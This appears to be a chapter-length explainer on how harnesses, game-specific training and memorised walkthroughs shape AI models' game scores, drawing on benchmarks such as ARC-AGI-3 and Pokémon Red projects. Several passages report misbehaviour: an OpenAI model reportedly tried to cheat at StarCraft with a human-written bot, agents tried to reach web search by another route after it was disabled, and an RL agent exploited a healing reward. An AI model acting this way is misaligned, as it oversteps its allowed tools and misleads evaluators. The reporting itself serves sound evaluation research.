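Rodionov tested a general harness in September and October 2026. It gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex a working folder, a small program for sending actions, and a control script that prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early. Rodionov used the same code and prompts for the unfamiliar visual games in ARC-AGI-3, the labyrinths described in text in AGI Maze, and the 89 practical command-line jobs in Terminal-Bench. Each environment supplied its own description of the task and the permitted actions.

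Rodionov then changed one instruction. Instead of continuing until it had completed the task, the model was told to continue only while it could proceed confidently, and to stop and report any problem or ambiguity. No human read these reports. The control script responded by reminding the model of the goal and suggesting that it reread the description.

On ARC-AGI-3, the new instruction raised the average score by 1.4 to 7.3 points out of 100, depending on the model and its effort setting. In AGI Maze, it raised seven of eight averages, by up to 5.2 points, even though Rodionov had not used that game to choose the wording. On Terminal-Bench, the score changes ranged from −1.5 to +2.25 points, with no consistent direction. A change to a general harness can thus help in more than one game, but this one didn't clearly help with practical work.

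The agent with a harness made for ARC-AGI-3 still did better. Its harness sorted the records by level and attempt, required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked, and controlled when to restart a level. To see how much the restart control mattered, Rodionov added only that feature to the general agent. The model already had instructions in the game's description to restart after losing and otherwise avoid restarting. Rodionov now had a script handle the restarts and used the prompt to forbid the model from restarting on its own.

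| Model and effort | General agent | With scripted restarts | Specialised agent | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 | 60% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 | 34% |

In the first row, for instance, the restarts added 11 of the 18.3 points between the two agents. The specialised agent's lead fell to about 7 points with the strongest model, though some narrowing is inevitable as scores approach 100.

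Extra computation could also explain some of the gains. Scripted restarts roughly tripled the cost with GPT-5.5 at high effort. They raised it by less than 5% with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, so extra spending is a less likely explanation for that model's gains. The gains may also have caused some of the extra cost, because an agent that reaches more levels has more left to play. Rodionov's experiments do not separate the effect of using information better from the effect of more computation.

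More practice didn't always help either. Rodionov let the agent work through seven tutorial mazes with open maps before the scored maze. This lowered GPT-5.5's average in every comparison, once by 8.5 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol improved in three of four.

### When the model builds the harness

Developers don't have to write all the game-specific code themselves. In a chess competition on the website Kaggle, illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025. The usual remedy is for a developer to write a program that checks the moves. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had the model write it:

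1. The model writes one function that proposes moves and another that judges whether a move is legal.
2. The code plays ten copies of the game, each until it makes an illegal move, crashes or reaches 1,000 steps.
3. The model receives up to five of the failures with their error messages and rewrites the code.
4. A search procedure chooses which version to improve next, sometimes the best so far and sometimes a different approach. It stops when every move is legal or time runs out.

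Finishing the programs took 14.5 rounds on average. They then made only legal moves in fresh test runs of all 145 text games. The researchers had removed lists of available moves from some games so that the code could not copy moves from them.

The model chose each move, and if the move was illegal, the code rejected it and asked for another. With this check, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro across 16 two-player games and lost 38.2%. The code never chose between legal moves, so Flash must have had some strategic ability that its illegal moves had obscured. The result doesn't show that Flash is the better player, because Pro had no such check.

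In a further test, the code chose every move without calling the model. Across 16 one-player games, these programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high effort. The lead is uncertain, since GPT-5.2 played each game only five times, and it did better in five games while the programs did better in three. But the programs cost almost nothing to run. In Chollet's terms, each is a skill program, and the intelligence lies in the process that produced it.

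Letting a model revise its own harness does not always improve its performance. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, studied methods in which an agent repeatedly tries some tasks, examines its failures and edits its prompts, tools and memory. They ran this process on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, used 10 more to pick the best version of the harness and tested that version on another 34. The average score across three models was 63.2% with both the original harness and the revised one.

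Wang and colleagues also compared harness revision with trying each task five times on the same budget and using the benchmark's own tests to pick a successful attempt. Repeated tries raised the average from 67.6% to 82.0%, while revising a shared harness raised it only to 69.7%. Much of the gain that earlier studies reported on the tasks used for revision could therefore have come from extra attempts.

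The results were very different in games. The researchers started with a simplified form of the *VISTA* harness and let the agent revise it separately for each of the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | Fixed harness | Revises its memory | Also writes skills and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

The agents wrote tools for comparing frames, linking game states and marking routes. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to a perfect 100. In five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, revising the harness raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that revising the harness helps in games because they are unfamiliar, leave room for improvement and give detailed feedback. Each harness was fitted to a single game, so these results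 show that the models could adapt to a game, but not whether any of the finished tools would help in another.

If a model writes its own route-finder and uses it to finish a game, the route-finder is as much the model's work as the moves are. The developers deserve credit for the procedure that made the model write, test and revise its code. *AutoHarness* used the same procedure for every game, so one general harness produced the game-specific ones. The result is therefore better evidence of general skill than it would be if people had written the 145 checkers by hand.

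An agent deserves less credit for a win if someone else made the tool it used. Lane (2026) reported in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* that GPT-6 Astra tried to gain an advantage by using a human-written bot. A win with that bot would show that Astra can find and run software, which is useful in an office, but it would mostly measure the skill of the bot's programmer. The same problem can appear when an agent looks up answers. Rodionov switched off web search but later found attempts to search by another route in 15 of 8,424 task runs, and excluded every batch that contained one.

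Researchers can also test directly how good a model's tools are. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a C++ bot for StarCraft: Brood War, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. The model can compile its code, play practice games and read summaries of them. In the second version, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote the best bots, but they won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest bots written by people. An hour is very short for this work, so the figure is a poor guide to what Astra could build in a month. The best predictor of a model's score was how much it had practised against strong opponents, which was up to the model.

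### Playing in real time

When the game doesn't pause, a model that plays the match itself loses game time for every second it spends thinking. A bot written in advance avoids this problem because it can act without consulting the model.

Swerdlow, in *Brood War Bench*, had coding agents play StarCraft: Brood War against one another in September 2026. The 171 matches are the number needed for 19 systems to meet each other once, and the systems in the published top ten played 18 matches each. The results for two OpenAI models at different effort settings were:

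| Model and effort | Wins out of 18 | Actions per minute | Cost per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 18 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 16 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 14 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 11 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 13 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 12 | 18.1 | $9.23 |

Swerdlow found that older models tended to treat the match as a turn-based game, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. Newer models took their thinking time into account much more, but sometimes made the same mistake. Swerdlow suggests that this may explain why some models did better at lower effort. The evidence for that is weak, since GPT-5.6 Sol's best and worst settings differ by only two wins. Astra did better with more effort, even though it then acted only once every 4.8 seconds on average, so better decisions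 seem to have made up for the lost time.

None of the models played above a beginner's level. Astra's perfect record came against other models, so it doesn't mean Astra would beat a competent human. A harness that paused the match would have hidden the older models' main weakness, which was slowness. Running the same matches with and without pauses would show how much of the poor play came from slowness and how much from bad strategy.

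Code can also reduce the number of decisions without pausing the game. In Opper AI's *jevman*, a Pac-Man benchmark for decision models such as Jev, the model chooses a direction only at junctions and has two seconds to answer while the game keeps running. This helps the model only slightly, because most decisions in Pac-Man occur at junctions. But human players can also turn round halfway down a corridor when a ghost appears, which the model apparently can't do.

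### Deployed systems have harnesses too

Companies rarely use a model on its own. They give it tools, instructions and checks, and often have people work alongside it. Testing how well a model plays without help therefore seems pointless.

This objection holds when the same harness is available in the new task, or when the system can build a suitable one itself. Rodionov's general agent meets the first condition. With GPT-5.6 Sol and no change to its code, the agent that played the mazes also completed 84% to 87% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. It would make little sense to discount its score for using the shell, the files and the control script, since they are just as available for work as for games.

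Jev's run does not show that it can solve unfamiliar problems, because it had a guide that existed only because people already knew how to finish Pokémon Red. A company could write a procedure manual and a menu of permitted actions for, say, handling refund requests, and Jev might do well with them. But the company would have to test Jev in that harness to find out, and the system's cost would include building the harness and any coaching by a stronger model.

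Systems that build their own harness still depend on feedback, which games provide in plenty. When Wang and colleagues withheld the tests that showed whether a Terminal-Bench task had succeeded, revising the harness lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. A model that writes excellent tools for a game with a visible score could therefore make its own tools worse in a job where it doesn't find out promptly whether its work is right. It also needs a place to make mistakes safely. The programs in *AutoHarness* became reliable because the model could learn from illegal moves that did no harm. A system that handles bank transfers would need a realistic simulation to learn the same way.

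## Training on the game itself

A harness helps the model through code that people can read or switch off. Developers can also build help into the model's weights by training it on the game before the run begins. In Lantern Maze, a network that has practised a million rounds needs no map, menu or route-finder, because training has already linked each square to a good move. Inspecting the harness would not reveal this training.

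Knowledge of a game can enter the weights through imitation, in which the network learns to copy recorded play, or through reinforcement learning.

### Copying recorded play

Imitation starts from a recording of someone playing, cut into pairs of a situation s and the move a that the player made in it. The network, with weights θ, gives every possible move a probability π(a | s). Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

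L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The sum runs over all N recorded pairs. A pair adds 0.11 to the total if the network gives the player's move a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is only 0.1. The formula doesn't include who won the game. The network lowers the total by giving the player's moves higher probabilities, so it learns the player's mistakes along with the good moves.

A network can learn to play a game scenario from a small amount of recorded play. In *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters*, Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt (2026) trained a network of 1.3 million weights on one scenario of the shooter Doom, a round arena in which enemies close in from all sides. One of the researchers recorded 31,645 frames by playing it for about two hours. The network receives each frame as a grid of 40 × 25 text characters, with the distance to each spot added from the game's data,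 and chooses between shooting, moving forward, turning left and turning right. Because players often press two keys at once, the researchers gave every action a score, 0.85 for pressed keys and 0.05 for the others, and trained the network to match the resulting probabilities. On frames outside the training set, its top choice matched the player's 57.7% of the time.

Golchinfar and colleagues then compared it with four language models that received the same grid and distances as text. A decision was due every 0.11 seconds at normal pace and every 0.57 seconds at the slower pace.

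| Model | Seconds per decision, normal pace | Kills, normal pace | Kills, slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.03 | 178 in 10 rounds | 10 in 10 rounds |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.9 | 8 in 10 rounds | 5 in 10 rounds |
| Nemotron-120B | 8.9 | 3 in 5 rounds | 0 in 5 rounds |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.3 | 2 in 3 rounds | 1 in 3 rounds |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 0 in 10 rounds | 0 in 10 rounds |

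The comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage. They were small or old by 2026 standards, and their prompt explained the grid and listed the actions but never gave them a goal. GPT-4o-mini mostly turned on the spot and avoided the enemies, which was reasonable given that the prompt didn't ask it to kill them. The language models were also too slow, and even the fastest took several times longer than the game's normal pace allowed.

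At the slower pace, the trained network's lead shrank to 10 kills against 5, mainly because its own score fell from 17.8 kills per round to one. Each choice now covered 20 game ticks, but the network had learned from choices four ticks apart. Two hours of play had made a tiny network far better than these general models at one task, under the conditions it was trained in. The researchers acknowledge that other Doom levels would need more training data.

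### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning needs no recording. The network plays, receives a reward r after each step, and training adjusts the weights to make the expected total as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E stands for the average over many playthroughs. The discount γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) used a γ of 0.997. A reward 333 steps ahead then counts for about 37% of its value, and one 3,000 steps ahead for about 0.01%.

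In one experiment, their agent could pick its first creature. Squirtle is the best choice against the first gym leader, Brock, but the agent consistently took Charmander because reaching Squirtle required one more button press. Choosing any creature earned an immediate reward, and the discount made that reward worth slightly more if it came one step sooner. The fight with Brock was more than 3,000 steps away, so the discount left it too little weight to affect the choice.

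Long games have a further problem. A network that begins by pressing random buttons will practically never win a badge, so a reward for badges alone gives it nothing to learn from. Developers therefore add smaller rewards for signs of progress, a practice known as reward shaping. To choose them, they have to know the game. The agent of Pleines and colleagues earned four kinds of reward:

| Reward for | Amount | Human knowledge behind it | Effect in training |
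|---|---|---|---|
| A story event, such as beating a trainer | 2 | Which events belong to the story | Agents often skipped the second badge, which the next stretch did not require |
| A map square not yet visited | 0.005 | Progress requires travel | Without it, agents passed no milestones; at ten times the amount, they explored and avoided battles |
| Regaining health | 2.5 × the share regained | Teams need healing to get far | Some agents sought out damage in order to heal |
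| The team's levels | 0.5 per level up to a total of 22, then a quarter of that | The strength needed for the second gym | Agents passed more milestones without it |

With these amounts, one story event is worth 400 new squares. Nothing in the game dictates that ratio.

The healing reward failed most clearly when the agent started with Bulbasaur. The agent learned to fight wild bats in a cave with a move that drains the opponent's health, while the bats drained health back. These battles went on almost endlessly and kept triggering the healing reward. The agent healed about 399 times per playthrough, compared with 13 for the standard agent, so it did well by the measure it was trained on, but it never reached the next city.

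The standard agent, a network of two million weights that pressed single buttons, reached the second gym's city in 85% of test playthroughs. It took about 25,300 steps on average, compared with 11,200 for skilled human players. It beat the second gym leader in 27% of playthroughs but never completed all the tasks the researchers had set in that city. That stretch is about a fifth of the game. Soon afterwards, a tree blocks the way. To remove it, the player has to get an item, use it to teach a creature to cut, and then select that move from a menu. Nothing earlier in the game requires any of this, and no reward encouraged it.

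Training of this kind was still fragile a year later. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) describes agents that repeat the same actions, keep opening menus or wander aimlessly. The researchers built several layers of countermeasures for an agent whose tasks were to leave the house, reach the tall grass and win the first battle.

### A small network finishes Pokémon Red

David Rubinstein, a co-author of the paper by Pleines and colleagues, and his team trained a network that did finish the game. According to *RL Algorithm and Policy*, a page on the project's website, the network has about five million weights (20 megabytes), making it roughly a hundred-thousandth the size of DeepSeek's language model. Training took between seven hours and a week, according to *The Environment*, another page on the site. An average person needs about 25 hours to finish the game.

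The network received a shrunken grey picture of the screen, a record of the squares it had visited, the number of the current map, the contents of the bag and eleven values for each creature in the team. It also received 2,560 on/off flags from the game's memory, many of which record story events. The team changed the game as well:

- Play began after the first errand, with a starting creature that could learn to cut down trees.
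- Money never ran out, and a script threw away unimportant items when the bag was full.
- Scripts taught the moves for crossing water and pushing boulders, and used the water move and a flute wherever the story required them.
- A script solved the boulder puzzles.
- At the end of the game, the software blocked the exit from the final area.

The team gave the agent more of the route by rewarding it for entering particular maps. They disliked doing this, but the network could not understand the game's text and had no other way of finding out where to go. Many copies of the game ran during training, and whenever one reached a required objective, all the others loaded its saved game and continued from there.

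Boulder puzzles like these held up Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Victory Road. A viewer who knew only that the small network had finished and those two models had not would wrongly conclude that the network is better at puzzles. But the network still did much of the playing itself, because the scripts did not cover battles or ordinary walking. It had to learn both by pressing single buttons, a task at which Jev had failed.

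Finishing Pokémon Red therefore does not require general ability if people put enough knowledge of the game into the rewards, inputs and scripts. The network takes inputs specific to the game, such as the number of steps left in the Safari Zone, and has no way to receive other material, such as an email. This does not show that every system that finishes the game lacks general ability. A general model that finishes by reading the dialogue uses a different method, and the small network's win is not evidence of how well that method works elsewhere.

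### Specialists against general models

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in the second half of 2025 in which both kinds of system attempted the same tasks. One track was for battles between players, and the other was for reaching and beating the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald as fast as possible.

Specialists dominated the battles. The final tournament had 16 places, eight for each of two rulesets. Teams that built on the organisers' own reinforcement-learning players took 13, another reinforcement-learning system took one, and a program that searches through possible continuations took two. No team that relied on a language model's reasoning was among the top entrants.

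In the race, 22 teams submitted valid entries and six completed the route. The winner, Heatz, took 40 minutes and 13 seconds, and a team using only reinforcement learning came second in nearly twice that time. The fastest entrant that played using a language model in a harness took 1 hour and 29 minutes, slightly more than the average human player's 1 hour and 22 minutes. A top human speedrunner took 18 minutes.

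Karten and colleagues conclude that specialist methods outperform generalist language models. The specialist methods did finish faster, but the game kept running while the entrants decided what to do, and ranking them by number of actions gives a different order. Deepest, a team that used a language model and came fifth, finished in 649 actions, compared with 1,608 for Heatz, but lost time while its model was choosing its actions.

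Slow decisions can make a model lose a game it would win if the game waited, as an experiment in *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 12 commercial video games, shows. When StarCraft II paused for each decision, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every match against a hard computer opponent, and GPT-4o-mini won 75%. In real time, all three lost every match. Their average time per decision ranged from 20 to 99 seconds. Against an easy opponent in real time, GPT-4o won every match, while the other two still won none.

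The winning entry also relied heavily on a general language model, which split the route into subgoals and wrote a script for each one. A network then learned to imitate the scripts, and reinforcement learning made it faster. The system was a specialist at race time, but the language model had done the planning that Pleines's and Rubinstein's teams did by hand when they designed their rewards.

Karten and colleagues compared 16 language models' scores in Pokémon battles with their results on 49 standard tests. The strength of the rank correlation (0 for no relation, 1 for the same order) was 0.45 on average and 0.77 at most. An average of 0.45 is a moderate relation, so they overstate the case when they call battling nearly orthogonal to (almost independent of) the standard tests. Still, the standard tests predict one another much better than they predict battles. With only 16 models, the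 individual correlations are also uncertain. A model's rank in this game is a poor guide to its rank in other work, and vice versa.

### Fine-tuning a language model on games

The Pokémon and Doom networks had no knowledge before training. Developers can also fine-tune a language model, which already has general skills, on recorded play. Park and colleagues did this with two small open models, the one-billion-weight and three-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2. They collected play from stronger models, such as GPT-4o, on all 12 games and kept the best-scoring play, about 11,000 examples. They then had GPT-4o reword the instructions ten times to add variety.

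The researchers tested the models on new scenarios in games from the training set, such as unfamiliar characters or stages. To test the models on new games, they fine-tuned them on ten games and held back Super Mario and 2048. They tested skill outside games with WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a requested product. The table shows average scores out of 100 before and after fine-tuning.

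| Test | 1 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Street Fighter III, new scenario | 0.0 → 42.0 | 12.0 → 40.0 |
| Darkest Dungeon, new scenario | 0.0 → 93.4 | 87.2 → 92.0 |
| Slay the Spire, new scenario | 0.0 → 8.0 | 0.0 → 10.7 |
| StarCraft II, new scenario | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Baba Is You, new scenario | 20.0 → 20.0 | 20.0 → 20.0 |
| Super Mario, untrained game | 18.7 → 26.7 | 31.8 → 34.4 |
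| 2048, untrained game | 0.1 → 2.8 | 0.1 → 3.1 |
| WebShop, easy | 2.7 → 0.5 | 0.0 → 8.4 |
| WebShop, hard | 1.9 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 12.6 |

Park and colleagues attribute most of the gain in the trained games to the models giving valid actions more often. The one-billion-parameter model's jump from 0 to 93.4 in Darkest Dungeon fits this explanation, because a model scores nothing if the game rejects its answers, however well it understands the position. Fine-tuning brought no improvement in games that required real planning or spatial reasoning, such as StarCraft II and the rule-changing puzzle Baba Is You.

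The results on the two untrained games are thin evidence for Park and colleagues' conclusion that the models had learned decision-making routines that carry over. In Super Mario, the larger model gained 2.6 points, but scores varied by about 7 to 12 points between attempts. In 2048, the models improved from almost nothing to about 3, while human novices scored 22.7. The larger model, which has three billion parameters, also improved in WebShop. That result is more interesting because shopping has little in common with fighting games beyond reading a state and answering with a permitted action. However, the smaller model got worse at the same task.

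Imitation depends heavily on the quality of the recorded play. Training the three-billion-parameter model on the worst-scoring games instead of the best lowered its result in Darkest Dungeon from 87.2 to 40.0, far below its result before training.

### The generalization gap

To measure how much of a system's skill depends on the exact levels it practised, researchers train it on some levels and test it on others. The difference is the generalization gap:

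gap = score on training levels − score on unseen levels

Suppose a network practises on 100 versions of Lantern Maze with different walls. It then opens the door in 95% of those mazes and in 60% of new ones, so its gap is 35 points. Chollet's lookup table, filled in for the 100 mazes, would have a gap of nearly 100 points. A gap should be reported with its two scores, because a poor player that succeeds in 20% of both old and new mazes has a gap of zero.

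Many early Atari results included no test on unseen levels, since agents trained and played on the same levels of the same game. CoinRun (2019) and Procgen (2020) used a program to generate a large variety of levels, so that researchers could keep some back for testing. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents trained on varied levels can still learn to pursue the wrong goal. Failures are also difficult to interpret when the new levels are harder, because a drop in performance may only reflect the added difficulty.

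Blüml and colleagues made Atari games easier. The games' source code is not public, so they overwrote values in the console's memory while each game ran. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts. In the table-tennis game Pong, they made the opponent stand still while the ball flew towards the agent.

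The change to Pong shows that agents had learned a shortcut: they judged the ball's height from the height of the opponent's paddle. This works well in the normal game because the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. A viewer would think the agent was watching the ball. A map of the parts of the screen that influence the network would seem to confirm this, because it highlights the ball as well as both paddles.

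About 130 people took part in a comparison on 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the altered version. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. The trained agents had each practised for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play, but did much worse on the altered version in most games. The most robust type, IMPALA, still lost more than half its score in ten games.

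Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the counts overstate how often a random change would cause a failure. The people could also keep learning during the test, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. On a wider set of about 30 alterations to 17 games, every type of agent still lost a significant part of its score, but IMPALA still scored above the human expert level on average.

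The form of the input also mattered. Changes of colour hardly affected agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. One type of these agents, which chose its moves with a decision tree, lost less than 30% of its score in nine of the 15 games. The failures therefore come from particular ways of training and building agents, not from reinforcement learning itself. They still show that even a superhuman score on the training game does not establish what the system has learned.

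### Recognising a model trained on the game

A developer who shows a model playing a game may not say whether the model trained on it. Outsiders can look for signs of such training, though any of them can mislead: separate weights for the game, a lack of ability outside it, much worse play after small changes to it, and secrecy about the training data.

The most direct evidence of specialized training is that the game-playing model has different weights from the company's general model. But a company can also include practice on a game in the training of its main model, so shared weights don't rule out such training. A model with separate weights may also have improved at more than the game. The fine-tuned Llama models were separate from the originals, and the larger one had become better at shopping.

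Testing a model on other work is enough to show whether its skill came from training on the game if the model is something like the Pokémon Red network, which has no way of receiving any other task. The same test shows very little about a fine-tuned language model, which keeps much of what it knew and may write a decent letter even if its skill in the game comes from ten thousand recorded rounds. To find out, a tester would have to compare it with the original model on the same game and in the same harness, as Park and colleagues did.

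A collapse after a small change to the game, like those of the Atari agents, suggests that a player has learned the details of its training game. A model can handle such a change because its training included similar ones. A developer who expects testers to move the walls of Lantern Maze can train on mazes with moved walls. A model can also fail without having been fine-tuned on the game. Nobody had fine-tuned the *GameBoyWorlds* agent on Pokémon Red, yet it got stuck in a fan-made variant. Its model had probably learned about the official game in pretraining, which is a form of contamination, and could no longer use that knowledge in the variant.

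Undisclosed training data is a reason to ask the developer whether the model trained on the game, but it doesn't prove that it did, since companies also keep data secret for commercial reasons. Disclosure can also be incomplete. The statement that a model "was not trained to play Pokémon" could be true of its reinforcement learning and fine-tuning even if its pretraining text contained dozens of walkthroughs.

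The hardest case is a general model whose ordinary training contained many games. Suppose a company trains every new model on 500 games, including Lantern Maze. The model has a single set of weights, writes good software and copes when the walls move. It would pass all the checks, even if the company published a long report on its training that described the games only as "a range of interactive environments". Its general skill may be real, and practice on so many games may have helped produce it. But when it opens the door in Lantern Maze, it is playing a training level, and its success can't show what it would do in a game it has never practised.

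## Knowledge of the game and tests on unseen games

A language model can learn a lot about a game without being trained to play it, because its pretraining text may contain walkthroughs, maps, forum posts and records of games people played. This contamination is easy to mistake for reasoning because the model turns what it has learned into moves and explanations.

### Walkthroughs in the training data

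Pretraining resembles copying recorded play, except that the recordings are text. The model learns to predict the next word of a document from the words before it. Suppose one document is a guide to Lantern Maze with the line "at the first fork, go east". When a harness later describes the first fork, "go east" becomes a likely answer. The model may add that the eastern passage looks unexplored, since players' posts contain many such remarks. A model that had worked out the route for itself could give the same answer.

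Zork is a text adventure from 1977 in which the player explores an underground empire by typing commands such as "open mailbox". Fans have published complete solutions. *Playing With AI* (2026) tested chat models on Zork I without putting any solution in the prompt, and presents this as a test of problem-solving rather than memorization. But the models may have learned a solution in training. Even the shorter of the paper's two prompts identified the game as Zork, which makes it easier for a model to recall what people have written about it.

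Long text adventures remain difficult for models, even if they can recall such text. In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested models on a large collection of these games. On 54 games written for human players, including Zork, the best models earned less than 25% of the available points within 100 steps. The step limit partly explains the low scores, since some of the games take more than 500 steps to finish.

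A model can have the full solution to a game and still fail to carry it out. In Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?*, several models and one person played Zork I with the manual, a map and a full guide, so prior knowledge mattered much less. The person scored all 350 points in 360 actions, while OpenAI's o3-pro scored 222 in 348. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the guide closely but couldn't climb a chimney on the route because it had picked up a leaflet at the start. GPT-5.4 Pro, added to the test in April 2026, got stuck near the end because it had died earlier. Each model played only once.

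A tester can also quiz a model about the game before it plays. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games, used ten questions about specific situations. GPT-4o gave contaminated or invented answers to three of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no such answers, yet it played better. In one case, GPT-4o gave the correct action when quizzed but failed to carry it out in the game.

Recall seems to matter more in games that consist mostly of dialogue. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) had models write out scenes from the courtroom game Ace Attorney and compared the results with the real script. Models that came closer to the script also scored higher in the game. This does not prove that recall caused the higher scores, because a more capable model may both remember more text and reason better.

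### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Chess lets researchers vary how familiar a task is without seeing the training data. Openings fill thousands of books and web pages, but almost any game reaches a position that nobody has recorded before. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, prepared 500 positions of each of three kinds:

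- Well-known positions, which appear at least 1,000 times in a database of masters' games.
- Positions after ten random legal moves by each side. None of them is in the database, but they still look somewhat like ordinary chess.
- Random boards, with the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on arbitrary squares.

Each model received the position as text and had to name the strongest move. A chess engine then measured how much the move cost in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn:

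loss = min(max(0, value before − value after), 1,000)

A move that gives away a knight for nothing costs about 300. An illegal move counts as 1,000, the same as losing the game.

Every model played worse as the positions became less familiar. On the random boards, models that did little or no reasoning before answering played no better than a program that picks legal moves at random. They also proposed illegal moves much more often, although the rules for moving pieces are the same on every board. Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their most robust evidence that the models failed to generalise. Random boards may also make it harder to tell which moves are legal, for example when a king is in check and only a few replies are allowed.

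The experiment tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash at their lowest reasoning settings. Reasoning improved GPT-5's play, so the results show that models rely heavily on familiar positions when they answer quickly in chess, but not that a current model would fail on an unfamiliar board if given more time to reason.

### Checks for prior knowledge

Testers can change a game so that recall no longer helps, or helps less. The table applies the usual methods to Lantern Maze.

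| Check | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Rename items | The key becomes a spoon and the door a hatch | The old route still works, and a good reasoner loses a useful clue |
| Alter the rules | The door opens only for a player who has dropped the key | The new rule may simply be harder |
| Use an obscure fan-made version | A hobbyist's little-known sequel | The sequel's own guide may be in the training data |
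| Generate new levels | A program draws different walls | The model may still know a good strategy for the game |
| Keep the game private | Testers write a new game and never publish it | The model may have practised on similar games |

To tell lost recall from added difficulty, testers can give both versions to people who know neither.

Some prior knowledge is legitimate. A model that expects a key to open a door is using a general fact that will help elsewhere, which isn't true of remembering the key's exact square. Testing a model on a game released after its training data ended rules out such memorised details but not general knowledge. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model could not have read a guide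 to that challenge, but it could have read many guides to the first Slay the Spire.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tries to remove both kinds of knowledge as far as possible. The in-house studio of the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, made 135 small games for it, and players are not told the rules or the goal of any of them (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

On each turn, the model receives a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last action or select a cell. The game doesn't change until the model acts. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures. They rely on ideas that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist, things fall and some things act with a purpose.

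The studio also checked that the games differed from each other. If a single program that solved two games was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 fully private for a competition and uses the other 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models. Those models run on their companies' servers, which receive the games during the test. In its testing policy, ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to retain the data and acknowledges that some leakage is still possible.

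Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation used a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. So when the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of each game's testers solved it, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

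Scores depend on how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for a completed level:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the median number among first-time human players who completed the level. Thinking and running code do not count as actions. If the median human needs 10 actions, a model that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. In the foundation's official tests, the model that takes 100 would score 0%, because a run ends when the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

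The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. In a five-level game, a model that completes only the first four levels can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

A score of 25% could therefore mean that the model finished a quarter of the games as efficiently as a person, or that it finished all of them but needed twice as many actions as a person. Readers who take the score as a completion rate will underestimate how many games a slow but successful model finished.

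### Two kinds of overfitting

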